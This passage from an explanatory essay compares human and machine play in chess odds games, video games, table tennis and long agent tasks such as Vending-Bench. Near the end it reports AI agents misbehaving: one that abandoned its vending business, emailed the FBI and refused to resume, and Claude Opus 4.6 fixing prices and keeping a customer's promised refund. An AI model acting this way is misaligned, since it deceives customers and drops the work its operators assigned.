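On this account, the patterns also bring good moves to mind, so the expert rarely looks at bad ones. De Groot found that his strongest players searched about as deeply as weaker experts, although later studies found that stronger players search somewhat deeper. AlphaZero's network similarly steers its search away from most moves by giving them a low probability, and DeepMind's researchers called this search arguably more "human-like". But AlphaZero examined about 1,800 times as many positions in one second as de Groot's master did in his whole time choosing a move.

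### Chess engines against people today

Stockfish's developers say it is stronger than any human, even on old or low-end hardware. VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua* puts Leela and Stockfish above 3,600 and Magnus Carlsen, the world's highest-rated player, at 2,833. That gap would give Carlsen an expected score of about 1%, but engines and people are rated in separate pools, so their ratings aren't directly comparable.

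Games at *material odds*, in which the engine starts without one of its pieces, measure the gap more directly. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster and engine developer, runs versions of Leela for such games on the website Lichess. In March 2024 a standard version of Leela gave the grandmaster David Navara an extra knight and lost clearly. The developers then trained a network specially for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports an unofficial win over the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) reports another over Awonder Liang, whose rating was almost the same as Navara's. In January 2025 Benjamin, by then 60, became the first grandmaster to play at knight odds with something close to tournament time. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) covers later games at rook odds:

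| Opponent | Leela plays without | Time per player | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara | knight | fast games | 3–7 |
| Lenderman | knight | 15 min + 10 sec a move | 15–3 |
| Liang | knight | fast games | 9½–4½ |
| Benjamin | knight | 60 min + 30 sec a move | 3½–4½ |
| Jerusalem players (average rating 2166) | rook | 90 min + 30 sec a move | 22–9 |
| Top-50 grandmasters | rook | mostly 3 min + 2 sec a move | 44½–14½ |

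Leela moved almost instantly against Benjamin, so the times in the last few rows mostly measure how long the human could think, which matters a lot. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Kaufman, 2024) gives Benjamin's earlier record at knight odds, with ten minutes a game, as one win, 14 draws and 62 losses. With about seven times as long, he won the match. The difference between those scores is worth about 400 Elo points, though this is a rough figure because the match had only eight games. According to VnExpress, he won the first two by locking the pawns into closed, symmetrical formations, an old weakness of engines. The Jerusalem games also suggest that extra time helps the human. Leela Chess Zero estimates that people play about 600 points better at tournament speed than in blitz, where each side has only a few minutes.

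Even with plenty of time, most players need to make few mistakes to beat Leela. In Jerusalem, nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97%, on a measure that compares each move with Stockfish's choices. The project estimates that, at tournament speed, Leela without a knight would be an even match for a strong grandmaster rated about 2600, and Leela without a rook would be an even match for an international master (one title below) rated about 2400.

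In blitz, the handicaps are larger. In early 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to score above 50% over 30 consecutive blitz games in which the engine started without its queen and the player without the queenside knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that several grandmasters failed and only Jeffery Xiong, whose official blitz rating is over 2700, succeeded, by 20 to 14. The figures in all these reports come from the people who run the bots, but the games are public.

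None of this depends on examining millions of positions. Leela began the Benjamin match with a limit of 20,000 positions per move, and at queen odds its limit was 800. Deep Blue could examine almost two million times as many as 20,000 in three minutes. Kaufman (2025) explains in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* that a higher limit would have made Leela play worse. A deeper search scores every move as lost, because every move does lose against good enough replies. The program then picks the move that would hold out longest against a near-perfect opponent, instead of one that a person would find difficult to answer.

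So speed adds strength only if the search makes roughly the right assumptions about the opponent. Uri Blass, who took part in the same discussion, objected that a search that gets worse with depth must be the wrong search, and that a correct one would estimate how likely the opponent is to find each reply. Kaufman agreed but said nobody had yet found a better search for these games. After the first day against Benjamin, he raised the limit to 30,000 because a player with an hour on the clock sees more than a player in a fast game. Leela won the rest of the match by one game. By December 2025 the developers had also changed the search to examine more positions once Leela's game is no longer objectively lost.

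## Reacting faster in video games and physical sports

In table tennis and many video games, unlike in chess, the situation keeps changing while the players think, so a good decision can come too late. A machine may win such games through quick reactions rather than better judgement.

### From sensing to action

A player has to see what is happening, decide what to do, and start moving. The total time this takes is called *reaction time* in a person and *latency* in a machine. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026) gives the latency of Ace, the company's table tennis robot, as 20.2 milliseconds (thousandths of a second), compared with roughly 230 for elite human players.

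In fast play the ball travels at more than 20 metres a second. At that speed it covers 4.6 metres in 230 milliseconds, well over the table's 2.74-metre length, but only 40 centimetres in 20.2 milliseconds. People have a little longer in practice, because air resistance slows the ball and players often stand well behind the table. Even so, someone who waited to see where a smash was going would often respond too late.

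People manage by predicting the ball's path from the opponent's stance and swing, and they start moving before they know exactly where it will go. This works until the ball does something unexpected. If an unforeseen acceleration *a* acts on the ball for *t* seconds, the ball ends up ½*at*² away from where the player expected it. Suppose a player misreads the spin, and the ball curves with an extra acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, about as strong as gravity. After the person's delay of 230 milliseconds, the ball is 26 centimetres off, which is more than the width of a racket. After the robot's delay of 20.2 milliseconds, it is 2 millimetres off. The person's delay is about 11 times the robot's, but the error is about 130 times as large because it grows with the square of the delay.

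Quick reactions are therefore worth most when events are hard to predict, and much less when a player can plan ahead.

In video games the machine's delay can be even shorter. Many game-playing programs read the positions of everything in view directly from the game's data and send their commands without using a mouse. Developers can test how much of a program's success depends on speed by giving it a human-like delay, limiting how often it acts, and seeing how often it still wins. For a fair test, they need to retrain the program under the new limits, because a program that learned to play with instant reactions will do badly with a sudden delay, even if it could have learned to play well with one.

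### Speed limits in video games

In StarCraft II, players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and they see only the parts of the map near their own units. In January 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar, a program that had won every game of two private matches against the professionals Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar had taken fewer actions per minute than either player.

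Critics objected that average actions per minute was the wrong measure. During fights, AlphaStar acted far faster than any person can, and its clicks landed exactly where it aimed them. Professionals also click repeatedly on the same spot out of habit, which inflates their averages without achieving anything. A program that takes two actions a second for 55 seconds and 38 a second for the other five averages 300 a minute, a normal rate for a professional. But no person could match its speed in those five seconds, which may decide the game.

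The early AlphaStar could also see everything in its units' view at once, while a person has to move the camera to see different parts of the map. Komincz won a live game against a version that had to move the camera too, but that version had trained for less time, and one game is weak evidence of how much the wider view had helped.

Later in 2019 DeepMind published results for a new AlphaStar that had to move its view and could take only a limited number of actions in any few seconds, a restriction that Wünsch considered fair. On public servers, it reached Grandmaster, the game's highest league, with all three playable races. So AlphaStar could play extremely well without inhuman bursts of clicking. DeepMind had also changed how the program trained, so the results don't show how much the limits weakened it. The limited version was not clearly superhuman, because reaching the top league is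 not the same as beating the best players in it.

OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five heroes try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI gave it a reaction delay close to a person's before its matches against professional teams in August 2018, and it lost them. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. lolnow.gg's *Elon Musk wants Grok 5 to play against the “best human team”* (2025) calls this a spectacular loss for OG. OpenAI Five reacted no faster in 2019 than in 2018, so its improvement came mostly from much more training.

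The result leaves some doubt about how much better OpenAI Five was. If two teams are evenly matched, a given side will win 2–0 a quarter of the time. The program also read the game's data directly instead of from a screen, and the teams could use only a small selection of the game's heroes. OpenAI then let the public play against the program, which lost a few games.

The clearest test of reaction speed comes from Gran Turismo Sophy, a program Sony AI built to drive in a realistic racing game and presented in 2022. Sophy normally reacts several times faster than a person. Its developers retrained it with artificial delays, the longest about equal to human reaction time, and had each version drive timed laps alone. Every version still lapped faster than the best human drivers.

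So Sophy did not need quick reactions to beat people over a lap. But an empty track is predictable, because every corner is in the same place on every lap. The time trials don't show how well Sophy would race with delayed reactions against a rival who brakes or swerves without warning. The delay also left Sophy's other advantages in place, including its exact map of the track.

### The match between Grok 5 and T1

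The strictest limits anyone has proposed are for a match that has not yet been played. On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk announced that he wanted Grok 5, a language model from his company xAI, to play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026. League of Legends is another game for two teams of five. GameRevolution's *Elon Musk wants LoL World 2025 champions to face his Grok AI* quotes his two conditions. Grok could see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, with vision no sharper than a person's, and it would have "Reaction latency and click rate no faster than human."

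The Korean team T1, which had just won its third world championship in a row, accepted. Sheep Esports reported that a co-founder of Riot Games, the game's publisher, replied to Musk with "Let's Discuss :)".

Using a camera would deny Grok the direct access to game data that OpenAI Five had. The condition on "click rate" is less clear, because if it means an average, Grok could still act in bursts as AlphaStar did. Neither condition would stop Grok from clicking more accurately than a person.

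T1's best-known player, Lee Sang-hyeok, who plays as Faker, discussed the match on Korean television with Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to AlphaGo. According to NOWnews' *LOL電競世紀對決！Faker霸氣喊話：人類的直覺AI是無法完全趕上的*, Lee Sedol warned that Faker would be in great danger if Grok played without restrictions, because people have a reaction delay and AI does not. Faker said the two sides would agree on a limit. He argued that the match would be meaningless if an AI could dodge every attack in zero seconds, and he wanted judgement and positioning to decide it. IBTimes Australia's *Elon Musk's Grok AI vs Faker* quotes him as saying that chess may have fallen to AI, "but I believe we can win the match next year".

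The match had not happened by 10 November 2026. Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) had expected xAI to launch Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026, but in April the match still had no date. On 10 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, Musk still described Grok 5 as a future model and thought it should overtake a rival's within "2 or 3 months". By then T1 was no longer the obvious opponent either, because it had lost its world title. The 2026 finalists were Gen.G and Bilibili Gaming, according to 정 (2026), in *젠지와 BLG, 15일 오전 4시 월즈 결승 격돌…이기는 팀이 창단 첫 우승*.

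### How Ace plays table tennis

A game-playing program works with data, but a robot also needs sensors to find the ball and motors to move a racket. The time these take limits how fast it can react.

Nine of Ace's cameras take 200 pictures a second, and software combines their views to locate the ball to within millimetres. A ball moving at 20 metres a second travels 10 centimetres between pictures, which is close enough for the software to follow its path. Spin is harder to measure. Sony AI's *Outplaying Elite Table Tennis Players* says a ball can spin more than 160 times a second. At 160 turns a second, a ball makes four-fifths of a turn between pictures, which looks the same as a fifth of a turn in the opposite direction.

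Ace therefore has three more cameras, which follow the ball through swivelling mirrors and telephoto lenses. Each pixel in their *event-based* sensors sends a signal as soon as its brightness changes, instead of the sensor taking full pictures. This lets the system follow the logo on the ball and measure spin up to 700 times a second. Locating the ball takes about 10 of Ace's 20.2 milliseconds of latency.

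A neural network then controls the arm, updating its commands a thousand times a second, so Ace can correct a swing after starting it. The arm has eight joints. In Onmanorama's *Robot 'Ace' outplays humans, defeats top table tennis players* (2026), the project's leader, Peter Dürr, explains that competitive shots require at least that many, with three to position the racket, two to set its angle and three to provide speed and strength.

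The network learned to hit the ball entirely in simulation, by reinforcement learning. Sony's engineers started the simulated rallies from situations recorded in human play. A second network, called a *critic*, estimated how well things were going, and training adjusted the first network to improve those estimates. The critic had the ball's exact position and spin, while the network controlling the arm had only imperfect measurements like those from real sensors. This taught the controlling network to combine measurements and anticipate the ball's path without explicit instructions for either. Dürr had not expected the method to work on a physical robot.

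A robot that practises in simulation will play badly if the simulated ball behaves differently from a real one. Ace's trained network worked on the real arm without further training, but Sony's researchers kept finding errors in the simulated physics. When they began playing harder smashes, they found that their model overestimated air resistance at high speed. Real balls therefore flew further than predicted, and some of Ace's shots that landed on the table in simulation went long on the real one.

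### Ace's results against people

Ace first played matches under official rules in April 2025, against five elite players and two professionals. Nature Asia's *Robotics* (2026) reports that the elite players each had more than ten years of experience and trained about 20 hours a week on average. Ace won three of its five matches against them and lost both matches against the professionals, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone. It won seven of 13 individual games against the elite players and one of seven against the professionals, according to SlashGear's *Sony's AI Robot Took On Human Table Tennis Pros*.

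Ace's winning shots were similar to its average shots, while people's winning shots against it tended to be stronger than usual, mostly fast ones with topspin. Sony AI (2026) reports that Ace won 16 points directly from its serve against the elite players, who together won eight that way. Ace also reacted well when the ball clipped the net and changed direction, which is when a short reaction delay should help most. It returned more than three-quarters of balls spinning at up to 450 radians (about 72 turns) a second, but the fastest-spinning balls reach more than twice that rate.

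In December 2025 Ace beat two more elite players and one of two professionals. Between February and April 2026 it played eight professionals in best-of-three matches, all listed in Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). The world rankings below are each player's career best, and men and women are ranked separately.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date | Outside umpires | Ace's win rate |
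|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | women's 195 | 17 February | no | 100% |
| Shiomi | women's 32 | 26 February | no | 75% |
| Ono | men's 296 | 4 March | no | 0% |
| Shiomi again | women's 32 | 18 March | no | 100% |
| Okano | men's 179 | 18 March | no | 100% |
| Miyuu Kihara | women's 13 | 25 March | yes | 100% |
| Ryuzaki | men's 99 | 25 March | yes | 33% |
| Igarashi | men's 211 | 25 March | yes | 50% |
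| Miu Hirano | women's 5 | 21 April | yes | 100% |

Sony AI says Ace can now consistently outperform professionals under official rules. That fits its results against women well, since it won every match in all but one session and most of the matches in that one. Its results against men were much more mixed. It won every match against Okano, but lost every match to Ono, whose best ranking was the lowest of all eight players, and two-thirds of its matches to Ryuzaki.

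Hirano, who has won two Olympic silver medals in the team event, thought Ace could rank in the top ten among women and around 50th among men. She suspected that men with better serves or more power could break through its defence. Her estimate for the men's ranking looks generous, because none of the four men Ace played had ever ranked above 99th. Even so, it lost more matches than it won against one of them and won none against another. These samples are small, and Ace has yet to prove itself against the current top players of either sex, so its play is professional but not superhuman.

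Except for Shiomi in her second session, every opponent in these sessions was also playing Ace for the first time. Hirano said she normally guesses what an opponent expects and serves somewhere else, or attacks harder when she is ahead because she knows the opponent is discouraged. She could do neither against Ace because it showed no emotion and carried on after a mistake. It also moved into position early and stopped before hitting, which made it hard for her to tell where the ball would go. She might learn to read it with practice, as players do with difficult human opponents.

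The only evidence on this from the 2026 sessions suggests the opposite. Shiomi won a quarter of her matches in February and none three weeks later. But she is one player, and Ace may have improved in the meantime. Guilherme Maeda, who leads the evaluation of Ace's performance, says that each new opponent teaches the team something or reveals flaws it had not seen.

### How much Ace's reactions explain

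Sony AI tried to keep the speed and reach of its table tennis robot, Ace, comparable to those of a skilled athlete, so that it would have to win by playing well rather than through physical superiority alone. "It's very easy to build a superhuman table tennis robot," the company's president, Michael Spranger, told the Associated Press in a report the Los Angeles Times published as *A robot is beating human pros at table tennis*. Such a machine could suck in the ball and fire it back faster than anyone could return it.

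John Billingsley, who helped start robot table tennis contests in 1983, questioned whether the matches were fair. He told the Associated Press that Sony had used "sledgehammer techniques", and that a person with two eyes stands little chance against so many cameras. His criticism is reasonable, because Sony limited how Ace could hit the ball but left it with an elevenfold advantage in reaction time. We can't tell from the matches how well Ace would do with a human-like delay, because it played them all at full speed.

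They do show that quick reactions were not enough. Ace already had its 20.2-millisecond latency in April 2025, when it lost to both professionals. By the following spring, Sony had cut the time Ace took to detect the ball from about 10 milliseconds to 8.5. A ball travelling at 20 metres a second moves 3 centimetres in the time saved. That helps a little, but it is unlikely to explain how Ace went from losing to professionals to beating most of them.

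Sony also made many other changes during that year. Its engineers roughly doubled the size of the network that controls the arm, to about 4.5 million adjustable numbers, and trained it to aim in three directions with three kinds of spin. They also made the robot more than 4 kilograms lighter and fitted stronger motors to two of its joints. Its serves became more varied and worked more reliably outside the simulation. Sony doesn't report how much each change contributed.

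Even with such fast sensing, Ace had to learn to anticipate, because its arm's weight and motor strength still limited how quickly it could move. Professionals' shots left it less time to reach the ball, so the engineers added a reward for moving early to the place where it would hit the ball. Ace now hits about as fast as the professionals it faces, but it still can't produce their heaviest spin.

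Physical movement is even harder for robots that have to stay on their feet. In August 2026, a humanoid robot made by Galbot played the Chinese tennis star Zheng Jie in Beijing. Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026) reports that the robot returned forehands and backhands and coped surprisingly well with spin, but fell flat on its back when she sent over a high ball and made it run from side to side. It got up within seconds. Four months earlier, a humanoid robot had run a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human world record. Unlike a runner, who can prepare for the whole course in advance, a tennis player has to change direction whenever the opponent chooses.

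Ace also depends on people to improve. Simulation can generate any number of rallies, but Sony's engineers need realistic examples of good players' shots, which they can only collect by having Ace play against them. They added shots from the April 2025 matches and from later sessions with professionals to Ace's training, and used the same data to correct the simulated physics. As Ace improves, fewer players can hit shots it hasn't learned to handle. If it ever beats all of them, Sony will need another source of harder shots.

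## Endurance: human fatigue and the lapses of machines

Sony's table tennis robot Ace played on after a mistake as if nothing had happened. The endurance premise is that all machines have this advantage, because people get worse as play goes on and machines don't.

People make bad moves for at least four reasons. Fatigue builds up over hours or weeks and goes away with rest. Attention can lapse even when the player is fresh and the position is easy. Time pressure comes from the clock and ends when the player gets more time. Nerves depend on what is at stake and on how the game is going. All four can produce the same blunder, so we can rarely tell from one bad move which caused it.

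Time pressure also weakens engines, because they examine fewer positions, but they lose much less than the 600 or so Elo points that people lose when they switch from tournament speed to blitz. Over 60 moves, a game at 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move gives a player 24 times as long as one at three minutes plus two seconds a move, which is about four and a half doublings of time. If each doubling is worth 30 points, an engine would lose about 140 points from the same cut.

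### How small error rates add up

A single lapse in chess can undo hours of good play. Suppose a player has a 0.5% chance of a serious blunder on each move. If the moves are independent, the chance of playing 60 moves without a blunder is 0.995^60, or about 74%, so the player blunders in about 26% of such games. Cutting the rate to 0.1% per move reduces that to about 6%.

The formula also works the other way round. If a player avoids a blunder on each move with probability *p*, the chance of a clean run falls to *s* after *n* moves, where

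n = ln(s) / ln(p)

The chance falls to one half after 138 moves with *p* = 0.995, and after 693 moves with *p* = 0.999. An improvement of 0.4 percentage points per move, too small to notice in a single game, makes the run five times as long.

Fatigue and time pressure concentrate real errors in certain games and phases of a game, so the errors are not independent. Suppose a player never blunders when fresh, blunders on 1% of moves when tired, and is tired in half of all games. The average rate is still 0.5%, but only about 23% of 60-move games contain a blunder, and the player was tired in every one of them. Rest would eliminate this player's blunders, but it wouldn't help someone who blunders equally often when fresh and when tired.

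### What engines find in human games

Researchers can now measure human errors on a large scale by having a chess engine score players' moves. Künn, Palacios and Pestel (2023), in *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making*, followed 121 players through three tournaments that a chess club in a city in western Germany held between 2017 and 2019. Each tournament had seven rounds, all on Monday evenings. The researchers left out the first 14 moves of each game, which players often know by heart, and had Stockfish score nearly 30,000 later moves from 609 games.

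Stockfish marked 8% of these moves as meaningful errors, which include strategic mistakes and blunders. At that rate, if errors were independent, a player would have about a 12% chance of playing 25 moves without one. The players were mostly amateurs, with an average rating of 1,685 and an average age of 53, and the stronger ones made fewer errors.

Each player had 110 minutes for the first 40 moves, including 30 extra seconds for each completed move, and lost if time ran out first. Players moved increasingly fast from move 30 to move 40. The error rate was 11.3% over moves 31 to 40 and peaked at move 40, after which each player received another 15 minutes. This suggests that time pressure did more harm than tiredness, because tired players should have kept getting worse after move 40. The evidence is not conclusive, because games that last that long may differ from those that end early.

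The researchers were mainly interested in air quality. Sensors in the hall measured fine particles, which can enter the lungs and bloodstream, and the players did not know exactly what the study was about. The same people played in the same room at the same time of day, so the researchers could compare each player's moves on cleaner and dirtier evenings. They also allowed for temperature, noise, humidity and carbon dioxide. An extra 10 micrograms of particles per cubic metre raised the chance of a meaningful error by 2.1 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate.

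In moves 31 to 40, when players are short of time, the same amount of pollution raised the error rate by 3.2 percentage points, more than over the whole game. Künn and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes bad air more harmful. But errors are already more common in that phase, and the proportional increase was almost the same as over the whole game (27.6% compared with 26.3%).

They estimated that one standard deviation of pollution, about 13 micrograms, worsened play by the equivalent of 220 rating points. This effect is surprisingly large, and it rests on only 21 evenings, so a few unusual ones could have distorted it. A second data set, from Germany's top league between 2003 and 2019, gives it some support. Players there also made more serious mistakes when the outdoor air was dirtier, especially shortly before the time limit.

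Ageing affects players over decades. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Life Cycle Patterns of Cognitive Performance over the Long Run*, studied the games of world champions and their opponents. According to *Better than our predecessors*, from Sunde's university, LMU Munich, they chose chess because players leave a record of their whole careers, whereas laboratory tests usually measure performance at a single moment on abstract, unfamiliar tasks.

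The World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves* (2020) describes a study of more than 24,000 professional games from 1890 to 2014. According to Doggers, in *Top Chess Players Peak Between 35 and 45, Research Shows*, performance rose quickly until the age of 20, then more slowly until about 35, and declined after 45. The real decline may be steeper, because players who fade quickly are less likely to keep getting games against champions.

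The standard of play also rose during the twentieth century, and faster from the 1990s, when digital technology was spreading. Later generations played better at younger ages, which Strittmatter and colleagues attribute to greater experience, possibly gained through digital training. Computers may therefore have helped to raise human limits in chess.

### Would rest have saved the champions?

Even a famous case of exhaustion is hard to interpret. In September 1984, Anatoly Karpov and Garry Kasparov began a world chess championship match that would go to the first player to win six games, not counting draws. Karpov soon led by five wins to none but never won a sixth. By February 1985 they had played 48 games, 40 of them draws, and Kasparov had won three, including the last two. Florencio Campomanes, the president of the international chess federation, then stopped the match, citing the players'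 exhaustion, although both said they wanted to continue.

Karpov, who was 12 years older, may have been tiring, and Kasparov may also have learned how to play against him. When they started again in September 1985, in a match limited to 24 games, Kasparov won 13 points to 11. Karpov had not regained his advantage after several months of rest, so learning is at least part of the explanation.

Vladimir Kramnik's blunder against the program Deep Fritz in 2006 looks more like a pure lapse of attention. Kramnik, then the world champion, moved his queen and overlooked that the program could checkmate him on the next move. This happened in the second of six games, too early for the match to have worn him out. He could have drawn that game. He also lost the last one, and the match ended 4–2. With a draw in the second game he would still have lost the match by a point, although he might then have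 played the last game more cautiously.

Lapses could decide matches when people and programs were close in strength. Today's engines are much stronger than any person, and by the rough comparison of ratings made earlier, Magnus Carlsen's expected score against the best of them is about 1%. If perfect rest were worth 220 rating points to him, the same gain that Künn and colleagues estimate amateurs would get from cleaner air, his expected score would rise to about 4%, and most of that would probably come from draws.

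Games at material odds support the same conclusion. Leela plays level with a 2600-rated grandmaster when it starts without a knight. If its full strength is above 3600, the missing knight offsets about 1,000 rating points, several times the effect of air pollution.

Even a fully rested champion would almost certainly lose a match to a current engine. People may well have lost games because of fatigue in the 1990s and 2000s, but tired people have also won. Kasparov called himself exhausted in 1996 but still won that match, and in 2025 a tired programmer beat an OpenAI system in a ten-hour contest.

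### Errors that lead to more errors

A chess engine plays its hundredth game the same way as its first, because it chooses each move from the current position and carries nothing over from earlier games. Programs built on language models work differently. Developers train a *language model* to predict how a text continues, one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. An *agent* runs such a model in a loop, in which the model reads what has happened so far, uses a tool such as email or a search engine, and then reads the result. The text the model reads is its *context*, which includes its own earlier output, including any mistakes.

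*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that requires almost nothing except consistency. Each model was given a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Most models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. By the formula above, a model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

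Accuracy also fell from turn to turn, partly because errors already in the text led to new ones. The researchers tested this by replacing the earlier answers with invented ones, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, the largest models were still nearly perfect, so the length of the text alone did not explain their decline. They did worse when the history contained more errors, and making the models larger did not help.

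Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. They suggest it follows from how language models learn, since a text full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong sum. Unlike human fatigue, it depends on what the context contains rather than how long the model has been working. Removing the earlier turns reduces the problem immediately, whereas a tired person needs sleep. In most real tasks, however, an agent that deletes its history also loses information it needs.

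Models that reason in writing before they answer did much better. At turn 100, smaller Qwen3 models reasoning this way were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. The researchers offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, and the software removed their earlier reasoning from the context, so they approached each turn afresh.

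Reasoning also let models do far more steps in a single turn. Even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it, but with reasoning GPT-5 added 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet added 432. If each step carried the same risk of error, GPT-5 would make about one error in 10,000 steps, whereas a pocket calculator would make none. The researchers say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

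### Running a vending machine

Running a business is a harder test of consistency, because decisions have consequences weeks later. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had agents run a simulated vending machine. Each agent started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, and had to find suppliers, order stock, set prices and collect the takings. None of this is difficult on any one day. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, usually five to ten hours in real time, and each model had five runs. One person with no prior knowledge of the task also worked on it for five hours.

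| | Average final worth | Final worth in worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
| Human (one run only) | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model earned far more than the person on average, but in one run it sold nothing. The person thought they would be very unlikely to go bankrupt however many times they tried. That is plausible, but they did only one run, which is not enough to confirm it.

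Most breakdowns began with a trivial mistake. The agent read the expected delivery date in an email and tried to stock the machine on the morning of that date, before the goods had arrived. A person would have checked again later. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead declared the business closed, noticed that the daily fee was still leaving its account, and emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. When later reminded to continue, it insisted that the business no longer existed.

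In another run, o3-mini began typing out what it was going to do instead of using its tools, and continued for about 1,300 messages until the simulation ended. This looks like self-conditioning, in which each such message makes another more likely, but Backlund and Petersson did not test for it. A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash stopped selling and wrote gloomy stories about itself, then worked out from the date on an old email that its goods had arrived, and started selling again.

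The researchers also checked whether the agents failed because they ran out of memory. Each agent could read only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it had saved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling, on average, 51 days after this memory filled. Across models, the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped were only weakly correlated (0.17). In a separate test with GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse than agents with less. Memory limits are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, although losing old messages once the memory was full could have contributed to some of the later failures.

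### Longer runs and newer models

In 2025 Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro played the video game Pokémon Blue for much longer than this. Joel Zhang, a developer with no connection to Google, streamed its attempts online. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's report on the model, the first run took 813 hours to finish the game, and Zhang kept improving the software around the model during that time. A second run, with the software unchanged throughout, took 406.5 hours, or almost 17 days.

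No person could play for that long without sleep. The model also kept pursuing goals that took many steps to reach, even after setbacks. But the software helped it by translating information from the game's memory into text. When the model's context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat old actions instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal, but if it is right, the model benefited less from playing without rest as the history it had to read grew longer.

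Later results suggest that complete breakdowns have become much less common. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version of the vending test from Backlund and Petersson's company, Andon Labs. Agents run the business for a simulated year and must deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs.

In early 2026, TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reported scores of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. By August, Claude Opus 5 had set a record of $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). In the original test, every model had on average stopped selling before its run ended. An average above $11,000 would be hard to reach if models still stopped selling after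 a few months in most runs.

Progress has not been steady. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8, released between those two Claude models, performed worse than its predecessors. Opus 4.8 also fixed prices with competitors less often, and the company found none of the deception it had seen in earlier models. Some earlier profits had come from such behaviour, as when Opus 4.6 promised a customer a refund and then kept the money. The lower score may therefore reflect better conduct rather than a return of the old breakdowns.

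Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the year, more than five times Opus 5's average. This figure is calculated from what the simulation allows, and no person has shown that they can stick to such a strategy for a whole simulated year. It is also unclear from the gap how much of the shortfall comes from lapses. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a newer test of the same kind, notes that final results do little to explain why agents succeed or fail. An agent that never loses track of its business but pays its suppliers too much would also finish far below $63,000.

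## Practising without limit: what self-play adds

A machine that never tires can spend all its time practising. Shannon called the failure to learn from mistakes the chess machine's chief weakness, and self-play lets a program learn from its mistakes in any game whose rules a computer can run. But the program with the most practice isn't always the best player. In the board game Stratego, the first program to dominate the top human players had practised about 1/34 as much as an earlier program that did not dominate them.

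### How AlphaZero trains

DeepMind's AlphaZero starts with nothing but the rules of the game. As *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* describes, its neural network gives each legal move a probability, *p*, and predicts the result for the player to move, *v*. The network's adjustable numbers are random at first, so its early games are close to random too. Training repeats four steps:

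1. The program plays games against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 800 simulations. It then picks a move at random, with odds in proportion to how often the search tried each one. It also adds some noise to the network's probabilities for the current position, so that it sometimes explores moves the network dislikes.
2. It records each position, together with the share of the search's visits that each move received, called *π*.
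3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1. The program attaches this result to every position it recorded, from the point of view of the player to move.
4. A separate group of chips takes batches of 4,096 recorded positions and adjusts the network so that *p* moves closer to *π* and *v* moves closer to *z*. The next games use the adjusted network.

The adjustments in step 4 try to make a single number, the *loss*, as small as possible:

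loss = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

Suppose White has three legal moves and the search tried them 600, 160 and 40 times, so *π* is 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. The network had given the moves probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20 and predicted *v* = 0.2. White went on to win, so *z* is 1.

- (z − v)² is the squared error of the predicted result. Here it is 0.8², or 0.64, and training pushes the prediction up.
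- −π · log p measures how badly the network's probabilities match the search's choices. For each move, we multiply the search's share by the natural logarithm of the network's probability, then add up the results and change the sign. Here that gives 0.95. The lowest possible value is 0.69, which the network would reach by giving exactly 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Training therefore makes the first move more likely and the other two less likely.
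- c‖θ‖² adds up the squares of all the network's adjustable numbers, *θ*, and multiplies the sum by a small constant. (This *c* is unrelated to the one in the search formula.) It keeps the numbers small, which discourages the network from memorizing accidents of particular games.

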